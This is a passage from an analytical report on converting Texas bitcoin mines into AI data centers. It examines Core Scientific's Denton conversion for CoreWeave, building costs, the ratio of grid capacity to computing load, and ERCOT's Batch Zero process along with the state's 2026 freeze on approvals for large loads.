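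Flexibility does not shorten the wait for equipment that every site needs. Norris and colleagues cite waits of two to five years for transformers in 2024 and 151 weeks for high-voltage circuit breakers in late 2023. A flexible site still needs a substation, which was the slowest step at Corsicana. Flexibility would save the most time where the obstacle is a distant line or a shortage of generation for a few hours a year.

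Flexibility also probably does not explain how quickly miners connected in Texas. Most of the mining load running in 2023 had not registered as controllable, so ERCOT could not directly reduce it in an emergency. Those miners could switch off, and often did, but planners could not count on them to do so. Senate Bill 6 has since made some cuts in demand compulsory for new large sites in Texas.

An AI company has a strong reason to accept such a condition, even though it would keep computing at almost any hourly power price. Giving up 0.25% of a year's computing means losing about 22 hours. If accepting lets the site open one day earlier, that day makes up for the first year of cuts. If the site opens a year earlier, an owner earning $1,000 per MWh gains about $8.8 million per megawatt and loses about $22,000 per megawatt each year to the cuts.

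### AI data centers that reduce demand

Ordinary data centers have seldom taken part in such programs. Their operators promise customers continuous service and pay penalties for interruptions, and the payments for cutting load have usually been too small to justify the risk. Where several companies rent space in one building, the landlord would also need each tenant's agreement.

Training an AI model can pause and resume, as mining can, but answering users' requests ("inference") cannot wait. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body, estimates that training takes about 30% of the electricity a model uses in a year and inference about 60%. Operators can also slow the chips, move work to a data center elsewhere, or cool the building in advance and let it warm up during the peak.

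Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the southeastern United States, Europe and Taiwan. It signed agreements with two US utilities in August 2025 to extend the practice to machine learning. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the work within agreed performance limits. In October 2024, EPRI began DCFlex, a larger program of demonstrations with technology companies and utilities.

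If large sites could repeat the 25% cut, it would be enough in 60% of the hours that need any cut in the Duke model. But 256 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each draw only about 0.36 MW. A site the size of Corsicana would have to make the same cut with more than 2,500 times as much load, on the grid operator's schedule. For deeper cuts, owners would probably turn to batteries and generators. Those cost money and may need air-quality permits, and developers have to order them early enough to avoid further delay.

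## Converting mines into AI data centers

Since 2024, mining companies have leased a growing share of their power to AI companies. Publicly traded miners cut their hashrate by about 56 EH/s in the first half of 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%*, and much of the power this freed went to sites they were rebuilding for AI. At 20 J/TH, 56 EH/s requires about 1.1 GW.

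Public records describe one conversion in unusual detail. At Denton, north of Dallas, the mining company Core Scientific rebuilt its mine for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. OpenAI is the likely user. Construction began in November 2024, and by July 2026 the site had 262 MW of critical IT load.

### The mine at Denton

Austin-based Core Scientific came to Denton in 2021 and planned a 300 MW mine on city land. City officials expected it to double the electricity used by customers of Denton Municipal Electric, the city's utility, according to Voice of Denton's *New Denton cryptocurrency mining facility promises high revenue, raises environmental impact concerns*. The mine opened in 2022 beside the city's gas-fired power plant, according to Baxtel's directory entry *Core Scientific*. Community Impact's *Denton* (2026) reported that the company originally leased 31 acres and had access to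 294 MW.

Core Scientific's bankruptcy kept the mine from reaching its full size on schedule (KERA News, 2024). The utility collected everything it was owed, according to Terry Naulty, its assistant general manager.

The mine was a flexible customer, in that Core Scientific cut its consumption when wholesale power prices rose.

### Promised and actual delivery

CoreWeave's first lease from Core Scientific, in 2024, was for only 16 MW in Austin, Core Scientific chief executive Adam Sullivan said on the July earnings call (Core Scientific, 2026). By February 2025 the leases covered about 590 MW at six sites. Core Scientific (2025) announced the last addition, 70 MW that brought Denton to just over 260 MW. The other 190 MW or so at Denton must have come from earlier agreements.

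Denton's city council had to approve the change of use. In August 2024 it allowed AI computing in two mining buildings that were still under construction, and the utility expected the first AI load between April and July 2025 (KERA News, *Core Scientific gets approval to bring high-powered computing for AI to Denton*, 2024). In November 2024 the council let Core Scientific convert the entire site to AI, raised the site's power from 294 MW to 394 MW and extended the company's lease to 78 acres. KERA News' *Goodbye, crypto; hello, AI* (2024) gives the utility manager's completion dates for three conversions.

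The delivery figures below come from Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, which combines company statements with satellite images. They measure the capacity that Core Scientific had handed over to CoreWeave.

| Planned date | Plan | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | First AI computing | 8 MW on 31 May 2025 |
| End of June 2025 | 48 MW | – |
| November and December 2025 | First two conversions complete | 67 MW on 31 December 2025 |
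| – | – | 131 MW on 2 March 2026 |
| July 2026 | Third conversion complete | 262 MW by 3 July 2026 |

Core Scientific started on time but with very little capacity. By the end of 2025 it had delivered only 19 MW more than it had planned to deliver by June. It delivered three-quarters of the total in the next six months and finished on the date given to the city in 2024.

CoreWeave installed its computers after the handovers and had more than 16,000 AI chips online at Denton by mid-January 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026), which relays a report in The Information based on internal company messages.

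Over the 20 months from the start of construction, AI capacity grew by an average of about 160 MW of critical IT load a year, or 240 MW a year measured at the grid connection. Once its Corsicana substation was working, Riot added mining capacity there at a rate of 600 MW a year. AI capacity thus grew less than half as fast as mining capacity, even with the power already in place.

### Why Denton was late

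CoreWeave disclosed the delay on 10 November 2025 and lowered its 2025 revenue forecast to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion. On its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Michael Intrator blamed a data center developer that was behind schedule. He said the problem was with the "powered shell", a completed building that has electricity but still needs its interior fitted out, and added that "it's not a challenge for power". When an analyst asked whether the developer was Core Scientific, Intrator declined to name it.

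CoreWeave's accounts support his description. The value of equipment and buildings it had paid for but not yet put into service rose by $2.8 billion that quarter to $6.9 billion. The company was buying equipment faster than developers were finishing buildings for it.

The Wall Street Journal identified the site a month later. Heavy rain and wind in the summer of 2025 had kept contractors from pouring concrete and delayed work by about 60 days, according to TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). The Journal reported that design changes caused further delays, in a passage quoted by BFA Law. It also reported that Core Scientific had warned of delays since at least February 2025, before the summer storms, in a passage quoted by Hagens Berman. Both law firms are pursuing claims by CoreWeave shareholders and benefit from showing that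 CoreWeave knew early, but the reporting they quote is the Journal's.

The Journal also reported that the completion date had slipped by several months. Core Scientific still met the July 2026 date given to the city, so CoreWeave had probably expected the site earlier than the city did.

The named causes, which were rain, redesign and slow construction, all affect buildings rather than the grid. This is only weak evidence that electricity is plentiful elsewhere, because Denton already had a large connection when the work began. Intrator also claimed that power would be ample for the next couple of years, but his company sells future capacity, and he was better placed to know about the buildings than about the wider power supply.

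Core Scientific ran into similar limits across its sites. At the end of 2025, it had power running to 213 MW of AI capacity, short of its 250 MW target, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, an automated summary. Executives said that long waits for equipment such as transformers, and a shortage of experienced contractors, can delay a project more than power does.

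### What carried over and what Core Scientific had to build

| | Mine | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 31 acres, leased from the city | 78 acres |
| Power agreement | 294 MW, reduced when prices were high | 394 MW, available at all hours |
| Grid connection | Existing lines and substation | The same, plus two new on-site substations and rerouted lines for the expansion |
| Buildings | Air-cooled mining buildings, partly outdoor | Enclosed data halls, some in converted buildings |
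| Cooling | Outside air | Air conditioning and outdoor heat exchangers |
| Backup | None needed | Generators |

The land, the power agreement and the grid connection carried over, though Core Scientific had to enlarge all three for the expansion. It also reused some of the mining buildings, but they needed new cooling and backup power. The conversion went through several stages:

1. Core Scientific renegotiated the land lease and the power contract with the city, twice.
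2. Crews removed mining equipment and demolished what they could not reuse. Core Scientific later restated its accounts back to 2024 because it had made an error in recording property and equipment demolished during conversions.
3. Contractors poured foundations and built or enclosed the data halls. Recent AI racks are heavy and can each draw 100 kilowatts or more, so a metal shed is not enough.
4. They installed cooling. At that density, moving air cannot easily remove all the heat, so pumps circulate liquid through metal plates attached to the chips and then to heat exchangers outdoors. The August 2024 plan for the first two buildings included 60 heat exchangers.
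5. They installed backup power, including 22 generators for the same two buildings. Batteries typically carry the load for the moments before generators start.
6. Network companies connected the site to fiber routes with far more capacity than a mine uses.
7. Core Scientific brought power to each hall and tested it. The company usually begins charging rent within 90 days of that point, and CoreWeave installs its chips.

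In February 2025 the bitcoin miner Core Scientific had contracts for 1,300 MW of power. It considered about 900 MW suitable for AI, based on how close each site was to large cities and fiber lines, and kept the other 400 MW for mining. By March 2026 it wanted to move all of its capacity to AI hosting within three years. It then decided to stop mining altogether by December 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027*.

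### Cost per megawatt

Core Scientific agreed to spend $104 million on the 70 MW expansion at Denton, or $1.5 million per MW of critical IT load. That money covers the building and its basic power supply, and CoreWeave pays for everything else. Core Scientific reported that CoreWeave funded $226.2 million of its $279.2 million in capital spending in the last quarter of 2025, or 81%.

Core Scientific's next contract, a July 2026 lease of 530 MW at five sites to the chip designer AMD, is a better guide to the full cost. This time the company has to raise the money itself, and it expects the buildings to cost $11 million to $12 million per MW, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. At that price, 262 MW at Denton would cost about $3 billion, not including computers.

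Epoch AI estimates the full cost of Denton, including the chips, at $9.9 billion, or $38 million per MW. Its estimates for earlier dates give nearly the same cost per MW, so it probably applied a standard rate rather than adding up Denton's actual costs. If both estimates are roughly right, the chips and the network connecting them account for about $7 billion, more than twice the cost of the buildings.

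Reusing a finished building can cost less. A state filing lists $110 million of interior work on one existing building at Denton, which Epoch AI projects will add 20 MW by May 2027. That is $5.5 million per MW, though the filing may omit some of the power and cooling equipment.

Owners accept these costs because of the rent. The 70 MW expansion brings in $1.2 billion over 12 years, which is $163 per MWh of critical IT load (1.2 billion ÷ (70 × 12 × 8,760)). TheEnergyMag estimates that most landlords of this kind earned $140 to $200 per MWh in the second quarter of 2026, about what the newest mining machine earned. But a tenant commits for a decade or more and often pays for the electricity as well, while a miner's income changes daily.

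Rent from those leases has not yet covered the spending. The 14 companies that TheEnergyMag compared spent $18.6 billion in one quarter. Six of them were already earning recurring rent from AI customers, and their total capital spending was nearly 15 times that income.

### Why 394 MW of grid power supports 262 MW of computers

The grid connection has to be considerably larger than the critical IT load. Engineers size it for the worst hour, when every computer is busy on the hottest day of the year, allow for cooling and losses, and leave a reserve for equipment failures.

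| Site | Grid capacity | Critical IT load | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 394 MW | 262 MW | 1.50 |
| Hunt County, Texas (Core Scientific, planned) | 430 MW | 285 MW | 1.51 |
| Pecos, Texas (Core Scientific, planned) | 1,500 MW | 1,000 MW | 1.50 |
| Helios, Texas (Galaxy) | 800 MW | 526 MW | 1.52 |
| Corsicana, Texas (Riot, planned) | 1,000 MW | 910 MW | 1.10 |

Four of the five ratios are almost identical, so developers seem to use a common rule of about 1.5 MW of grid capacity for each megawatt of computers. Corsicana is the exception, either because its design needs much less cooling and reserve or because the developer intends to supply part of the peak from its own equipment.

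The rule has a large effect on a converted mine. Core Scientific uses 300 MW for mining at Pecos (Core Scientific, 2026). That connection can run about 270 MW of mining machines if overhead takes 10%, but only about 200 MW of AI computers.

The Denton contracts fit a ratio of 1.5 MW of supply per megawatt of computers. At that ratio, the mine's original 294 MW supports 196 MW of computers, close to the roughly 190 MW that CoreWeave had leased before February 2025. The 100 MW that the council added in November 2024 supports another 67 MW, close to the 70 MW of the February expansion. So about three-quarters of the AI capacity at Denton could run on the mine's original connection, and the rest depended on new power.

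In November 2024 the utility's engineers found that the last phase of the expansion would overload transmission lines, and they expected to finish the necessary work between 2027 and 2029. Core Scientific agreed to pay for that work and to build two substations, according to Voice of Denton's *Denton Approves Core Scientific Agreement for Major Infrastructure Investment*. All seven buildings were operating by July 2026, much sooner than expected.

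The utility may have finished the upgrades early or found a temporary arrangement. The site may also be drawing less than its maximum. The original 294 MW would be enough for 262 MW of computers if cooling and losses added no more than 12%, which is possible outside the hottest hours. CoreWeave could then use its full capacity for most of the year and would need the upgrades only in hot weather.

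### Constant power and MARA's objection

Fred Thiel, chief executive of the large mining company MARA, objected in 2025 that AI customers need near-constant power. A mine owner who hosts AI must give up the income mines earn by switching off and persuade the utility to supply the site at all hours.

The Denton case supports the first half of this objection. Under the new agreement, the site is an ordinary "firm" customer that no longer cuts its load when prices rise, and city officials described its AI computing as continuous. The change also affects the utility's other customers. When ERCOT is so short of power that it orders blackouts, each utility must cut a set share of the statewide total. Denton's share was due to rise from 0.5% to 1% once Core Scientific reached its full size.

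Core Scientific can also lose power in such an emergency, which is one reason it planned backup generators. Some in the city preferred the new arrangement. Council member Brian Beck argued that the utility could more easily match long-term solar and wind contracts to a steady load than to a variable one.

The second half of the objection, about persuading the utility, was easier to overcome. Denton's council approved the change unanimously, and the utility found no obstacle to supplying the converted buildings around the clock. In its engineers' models, overloads appeared only with the expansion. Denton owns its utility, though, and the power plant is next door, so other mines may have more difficulty. A site that connected on the condition that it switch off at peak hours could need new studies before it can run constantly.

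MARA has since changed course. CryptoPotato reported that by November 2026 it was adding AI infrastructure alongside its mining. Thiel's point about what customers need still holds, and mine owners have been rebuilding their sites to meet those needs.

### Other conversions

Several other miners have signed AI leases. The planned and running figures in the table are for critical IT load, except at Ward County, where they measure power at the grid connection.

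| Site | Contract | First delivery | Planned | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble, North Carolina (Core Scientific, for CoreWeave) | By February 2025 | 36 MW by December 2025 | 65 MW | 65 MW by May 2026 |
| Helios, Texas (Galaxy, for CoreWeave) | March 2025, enlarged later that year | Due in the first half of 2026 | 526 MW | – |
| Childress, Texas (IREN, for Microsoft) | November 2025 | Due during 2026 | 200 MW | – |
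| Ward County, Texas (Ionic Digital) | – | By August 2026 | 700 MW by the end of 2027 | 234 MW |
| Pecos, Texas (Core Scientific, for AMD) | July 2026 | Due early in 2027 | 200 MW in the converted mine | None |

Marble, North Carolina, is the closest parallel to Denton. Core Scientific handed over the site's full 65 MW by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC*. Marble is much smaller than Denton, and the company had power running to the whole site in 2025, but it delivered the last hall at about the same time as Denton's final buildings.

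IREN buys the chips itself and sells Microsoft the use of them, so it earns more per MWh than companies that lease out powered buildings, but it also bears the risk that the chips lose value. TheEnergyMag estimates IREN's AI revenue at about $807 per MWh across all its sites, compared with a median of about $180 for the leasing companies.

Ionic Digital had begun collecting rent on 234 MW at its Ward County site in West Texas by August 2026 (Raman, 2026, *Ionic's 700-MW Texas Data Center*). In September, ERCOT provisionally counted another 466 MW at the site as existing load in Batch Zero, its first group study of large sites, with a final decision due later in the year. The 234 MW is an upper limit on AI use there because rent can start before the tenant's computers are running. It also includes cooling and power losses, so at a ratio of 1.5 between total site power and computer power, it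 would support about 156 MW of AI computers.

Anthropic has also leased a Kentucky site from the mining company TeraWulf. TheEnergyMag reported that Anthropic's $35 billion agreement with the chip-rental company Lambda involves a Texas data center belonging to Hut 8, another miner.

### How much time a conversion saves

Core Scientific's two newest Texas projects give the clearest comparison between converting a mine and building on a new site, because the company is building both for the same customer. At Pecos, where the mine already has 300 MW, conversion began early in 2026 and the first AI hall is due about a year later. In Hunt County, near Dallas, the company bought a site with no substation. ERCOT approved its schedule for drawing power in 2024, but the first power will arrive in the second half of 2027 and the rest by 2029.

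Hunt County will take about three years from approval to first power, compared with one year at Pecos from the start of construction. The difference of about two years is similar to the 24 months Riot needed to get its Corsicana substation running. It is a rough figure because the Hunt County and Pecos periods start at different stages, and Core Scientific ordered long-lead equipment for Pecos in advance.

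Reusing a mine's buildings saves little time when a new site already has power. Core Scientific began converting its Denton and Marble mines and building three new campuses within little more than a year. In March 2026 the first phase at Muskogee, Oklahoma, a 70 MW project on new land, was complete and being tested, with delivery due by June. Marble, a converted mine of nearly the same size, was finished in May.

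### Moved load and new load

Converting a mine into an AI data center adds no load to the grid as long as the data center stays within the mine's connection. For example, 200 MW of AI computers and their cooling could replace a mine that draws 300 MW. ERCOT's approved total would not change, and its record of each site's peak load might not change either.

Converting a mine into an AI data center changes when the site uses power. Riot cut its power use by more than 95% during the August 2023 peaks, freeing that capacity for other customers. An AI data center on the same connection would normally have kept running. Each converted mine that used to switch off can therefore add nearly its full load to demand on the hottest afternoons, though it adds nothing to the total approved load.

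Expansions beyond the old connection are new load at all hours. The developers at five Texas sites plan a good deal of it:

| Site | Mine's existing capacity | New load planned |
|---|---|---|
| Denton | 294 MW | 100 MW |
| Pecos | 300 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Ward County | 234 MW | 466 MW |
| Corsicana | 400 MW | 600 MW |
| Hunt County | None | 430 MW |
| Total | 1,228 MW | 2,796 MW |

About 70% of the planned power at these sites is new load. ERCOT has approved the extra power at Corsicana, though it remained unbuilt in late 2026, and Core Scientific has an approved schedule for Hunt County. Ionic had only a provisional classification in September.

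Core Scientific expects to supply its largest campuses partly from on-site generators, and Sullivan named Pecos, Hunt County and Muskogee as candidates. On-site generation would reduce the amount of new transmission at Pecos, but the company would no longer be relying on the mine's main advantage.

### Delivered, contracted and planned capacity

Core Scientific shows how widely announced, leased and operating capacity can differ at a single company. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with AMD for up to 2.5 GW. AMD had leased 530 MW, none of it running yet, with half due in 2027 and the rest in 2028. AMD had also reserved the right to lease about 1.9 GW more.

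Core Scientific's CoreWeave contract is much further along. Billing begins when a hall is ready for use. Billed capacity rose from 120 MW at the start of 2026 to 395 MW at the end of June (Core Scientific, 2026) and 485 MW by 30 September (Core Scientific, 2026, third-quarter results). The remaining 100 MW or so was due by early 2027. Including the AMD leases, the company had about 1.1 GW under contract and had delivered 43% of it.

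No official count covers the whole sector, but company figures allow a rough estimate of its delivered capacity:

- Core Scientific had delivered 485 MW of critical IT load.
- Ionic's 234 MW at the grid corresponds to about 156 MW of computers, if they are all running.
- IREN reached AI revenue of $1 billion a year. At $807 per MWh, that implies an average of about 141 MW (1 billion ÷ 807 ÷ 8,760).

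These three add up to about 780 MW. The sum leaves out Galaxy, TeraWulf, Hut 8 and others, so it is a floor.

Spending figures suggest that the six landlords with AI income were renting out at most about 2.1 GW on average. If CoreWeave is one of TheEnergyMag's 14 companies, the other 13 spent about $12.2 billion in the quarter. Even if the six landlords had spent all of that, their income, at a fifteenth of their spending, would have been about $0.8 billion, which is equivalent to renting out about 2.1 GW at $180 per MWh. The true figure is probably well below this, because the remaining companies also spent heavily. The sector had therefore delivered something like 1 to 1.5 GW of critical IT load by late 2026.

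Contracted capacity was at least twice the delivered capacity. Core Scientific's 1.1 GW, Riot's 910 MW at Corsicana, Galaxy's 526 MW at Helios and IREN's 200 MW for Microsoft total about 2.8 GW, without counting other companies. Most of the undelivered contracts run into 2027 and 2028, so a large gap at this stage does not mean the companies have failed to deliver.

The sector has announced plans for roughly 30 GW of power. If each megawatt of computers needs 1.5 MW from the grid, the delivered capacity uses 1.5 to 2.3 GW, or 5% to 8% of the announced total. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, has written that many developers announce projects based on preliminary power estimates, often without financing, grid studies or equipment orders. It leaves the least likely projects out of its forecasts and moves others from 2026 to 2028 or later.

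Converting US mines could not supply all of the planned 30 GW. EIA found about 10.3 GW of mining capacity in the United States, roughly a third of that amount. Converting all of it to AI data centers at the usual ratio would yield about 7 GW of critical IT load. Nearly 20 GW of the planned power would still have to come from new grid connections, on-site generators, or mines in other countries.

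## How Texas changed its rules and froze approvals

Many expansions miners have planned at their Texas sites need an approval that the state stopped giving in August 2026. Five years earlier, a developer dealt mainly with the local utility. Texas has since added a review by ERCOT, a register of large mines, a law on who pays for upgrades and who loses power first, and a group study that allocates the grid's capacity. The early rules were a response to miners, and most of the later ones to a much larger wave of data center requests.

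### The rules that miners prompted

Before 2022, ERCOT had no separate procedure for very large customers and left each connection to the local utility. That suited factories, which take years to build, but a mine could be ready for power within months, so hundreds of megawatts of demand could appear before planners had allowed for it.

In March 2022, ERCOT introduced an interim process for sites of 75 MW or more that wanted to connect within two years. Utilities still did the studies, but ERCOT now reviewed them and had to approve each site before it could draw power. The process added some waiting but little cost. Even in 2026, a company could join the queue by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

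The legislature's first law on these customers, Senate Bill 1929 of 2023, applied only to cryptocurrency mines. Owners of mines that use more than 75 MW and can switch off at least a tenth of it must register with the Public Utility Commission (PUC), the state's electricity regulator, and report each mine's location, ownership and demand. Registering costs little and causes no delay. Data centers did not have to register, and in 2026 the PUC and ERCOT asked the legislature to require it, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*.

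### Senate Bill 6

Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers any new site of 75 MW or more, whatever its business. It sets a minimum fee of $100,000 for the initial study. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, lists four other duties. Applicants must:

- prove that they control the site;
- disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas;
- pay for most of the grid upgrades they need;
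- accept being cut off in an emergency.

The fee is trivial for a project that costs billions, so the disclosures do more than the fee to discourage speculation. The emergency duty is a bigger change. Miners had chosen when to switch off and were often paid for it, but sites covered by the new law must let the grid operator disconnect them when power runs short.

The law also limits sharing an existing power station's grid connection, a shortcut some mines had used. If the station was running before September 2025, ERCOT must now study each such arrangement and send the PUC its recommendations within 120 days (ERCOT, 2025). In *ERCOT Update*, Vegas (2026) told a Texas House committee that the aim is to keep the station available to everyone else during an emergency.

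The PUC spent the following year turning the law into detailed rules. In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed it to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). But the interconnection rule that the PUC adopted in September was milder than its March draft. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to reach their energization milestones (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026).

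A draft standard contract followed on 5 November, with comments due by 14 December. The customer would pay the full cost of its own connection, according to The National Law Review. The utility would also base a minimum bill on the peak demand in the contract, so a developer that reserved 1,000 MW and used 300 MW could no longer hold the other 700 MW cheaply. ERCOT could reassign a customer's unused capacity in some circumstances. Both terms are relevant to the roughly 5 GW of approved load that sat idle in Texas in July 2026.

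### Why studying requests one at a time failed

A utility studies whether the grid can serve a new site along with everything else its engineers expect to be connected. The result depends on which other projects they include. If a line has room for 500 MW and two developers ask for 400 MW and 300 MW, the line can serve either project but not both.

If the engineers leave the first project out of the second study, perhaps because its developer has not yet signed an agreement, both sites pass even though together they would overload the line by 200 MW. If the engineers include it, they tell the second developer to pay for an upgrade. If the first developer then withdraws, nobody needs the upgrade and the engineers have to start again.

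With hundreds of projects at different stages, almost every arrival or withdrawal changes the assumptions behind another project's study. ERCOT (2026) says it abandoned the method because new projects could invalidate the studies of projects much further along, and the restudies were slow and costly. Matthew Boms, who heads a Texas clean-energy trade group, told ABC13 that the old process "wasn’t built for hundreds of gigawatts" of requests. The process had been workable in 2022, when the queue held about 17 GW.

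The PUC approved the replacement on 18 June 2026, and ERCOT stopped reviewing individual studies after 10 July, according to a market notice to developers (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT describes itself as the first US grid operator to study large customers in groups and divide capacity among them.

### How Batch Zero shares out capacity

Batch Zero is the first of these group studies. To enter it, a developer needed a qualifying earlier study and, by 10 July, a computer model of how the site's equipment behaves when voltage or frequency changes. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18% acceptable on the first attempt. It removed 47 projects, totaling about 20 GW of load, because it received no model for them.

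ERCOT sorts the applicants into three classes. The September results below are conditional and come from The National Law Review.

| Class | Projects | Load | Average size | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW | Keeps the capacity that earlier studies gave it |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | 810 MW | Receives a yearly allocation from 2028 |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW | Waits for a later batch |

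"Base load" here means load that ERCOT treats as settled, not constant demand. The three classes add up to 496.5 GW, more than the 474 GW in the queue in August, probably because some base load belongs to sites that already run. Base load alone is nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand, which was a little over 90 GW according to recent accounts. ERCOT has promised to plan for all of the base load, though developers may not build it all.

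Studied projects compete for what is left. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Engineers build a model of the grid for each year from 2028 to 2032, with base load already in place.
2. They test it at the summer peak and in hours without solar power, and simulate the failure of lines, transformers and power stations.
3. Software calculates how much each studied site can draw without overloading anything. A site may get all it asked for, part of it, or nothing.
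4. ERCOT checks whether a single fault could disconnect more than 3,200 MW in any area. If so, it reduces the studied load there until the possible loss is within the limit.
5. ERCOT smooths the yearly figures so that no site's allocation falls over time.

In the last step, ERCOT sets a site's allocation for each year to the smallest amount that the grid can serve in that year or any later year of the study. For example, if the grid can serve a site with 200 MW in 2028, 350 MW in 2029 and 300 MW in 2030, ERCOT lowers the 2029 figure to 300 MW. By 2032 most studied sites should receive everything they requested, unless the upgrades they depend on are late or need more study.

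To commit, developers must then sign an agreement, prove that they control the site and post financial security, originally by June 2027. ERCOT repeats the study with only the committed projects to decide which lines to build, according to Willkie's *ERCOT approves implementing new batch zero process for large load interconnections* (2026). ERCOT (2026) set the security at $50,000 per MW for projects that it moved from base load to studied load. A 1 GW site would need $50 million, which is less than half a percent of what Core Scientific expects to pay for AI buildings of that size. That is easily affordable for a developer with a tenant, but probably not for one who has filed ten speculative requests.

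Once a site has been studied, its developer has two ways to draw power before all the transmission is ready. The developer can build generators on the site and accept a cap on what it takes from the grid, or let ERCOT automatically cut the site's consumption whenever nearby lines are full.

### The August pause

On 3 August 2026, four days before ERCOT was due to tell developers their projects' classifications, Abbott ordered the PUC and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before any could advance. ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), published that afternoon, postponed the classification. ERCOT also stopped approving data centers and mines of 75 MW or more to draw power.

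During the pause, ERCOT could still approve other large sites, such as factories, while data centers and mines of 25 to 75 MW kept connecting through their utilities (ERCOT, 2026). In April there were 157 of these smaller projects, totaling 8,766 MW. Sites that already had approval could keep running.

The freeze most affected 17 large sites that had finished every step except the final approval and had been due to start by the end of 2026. They plan to reach 6,608 MW over about five years, which is more than all of ERCOT's approved large sites drew in July. If that growth is spread evenly, it comes to about 1.3 GW a year, so a delay of a few months holds back hundreds of megawatts at first. The research company BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

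The audit has two parts. The first verifies eligibility for Batch Zero, and ERCOT can ask for deeds or leases, purchase orders for equipment, construction contracts and proof that a customer will use the power. ERCOT planned to inspect some sites due to start before April 2027, and to disqualify any project that failed the check or did not answer. The second part, a review of effects on communities, includes more than 250 questions for developers about water, power, tax breaks and local impact.

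ERCOT sent out the conditional classifications on 3 September (ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026)), but the final ones depend on the audit. The PUC had already excused ERCOT from the August deadline (ERCOT's *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (2026)). Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the commissioners that the study would also miss its 9 April 2027 date (Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026)).

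He gave no new one. The original schedule allowed about seven months from the start of the study to its results. If ERCOT does none of the work before the commissioners discuss the audit on 17 December, and starts right after, the results would arrive in late July 2027.

### The permit halt, and what was still frozen in December

Developers who could not get grid power quickly could generate their own with gas turbines, which need air permits from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ). On 21 September, Abbott told TCEQ to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT had finished its audit, so both options were officially closed for eight weeks.

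| Date (2026) | Grid connections | Environmental permits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Abbott orders the audit; ERCOT pauses Batch Zero and approvals | TCEQ continues normal reviews |
| 21 September | Paused | Abbott orders a halt |
| 13 November | Paused | Governor's office tells TCEQ that ERCOT has gathered its community information |
| 16 November | Paused | TCEQ is issuing permits again |
| 28 November | No public notice that the pause has ended | Normal reviews |
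| 10 December | ERCOT's two audit reports due | – |
| 17 December | PUC due to discuss the reports | – |

La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that in October, during the permit halt, the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that TCEQ was still clearing some construction permits. TCEQ then suspended those permits and switched off its automated filing system, so staff had to review paper applications. The groups also reported preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects, but Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved. The first data center permit after the halt appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern, citing Politico.

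A project with a new air permit still could not draw grid power without ERCOT's approval, so news stories that Texas had lifted its freeze in November were only partly right, as The National Law Review points out. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), dated 3 December, reported that 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions and that the audit was still due on 10 December. It did not mention an end to the grid pause.

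### The arguments over the freeze

In his letter of 3 August, Abbott said he was ordering the audit because some data centers had not answered a state survey of their water and power use. He added that his priority was Texans' "safety and quality of life" (Office of the Texas Governor (2026), *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*). He was also running for re-election, and his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called in July for a ban on new data center approvals until the legislature passed new laws (Bickerton (2026), *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). The timing suggests that the campaign influenced him, although the problem he described was real. PUC chairman Thomas Gleeson had said in June that much of the load in the queue would never arrive.

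Some developers welcomed, or at least accepted, stricter standards. Within a week of Abbott's order, the Bitcoin miner MARA and the data center company Skybox promised to meet his standards, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026). They could benefit if the audit removes speculative projects ahead of them in the queue. ERCOT asked developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers, but only six had agreed by 3 December. Seely attributed this partly to worries about revealing exact locations, and offered to publish only the county.

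Utilities raised a narrower objection before the PUC approved the batch rules. American Electric Power (AEP), which owns transmission lines in Texas, warned that ERCOT was writing cost rules into its planning guide while the PUC was still deciding them. ERCOT (2026) kept the provisions for the time being and waited for the commissioners' guidance. A milder version of the problem AEP described occurred in September, when the PUC changed its proposed fees and deadlines.

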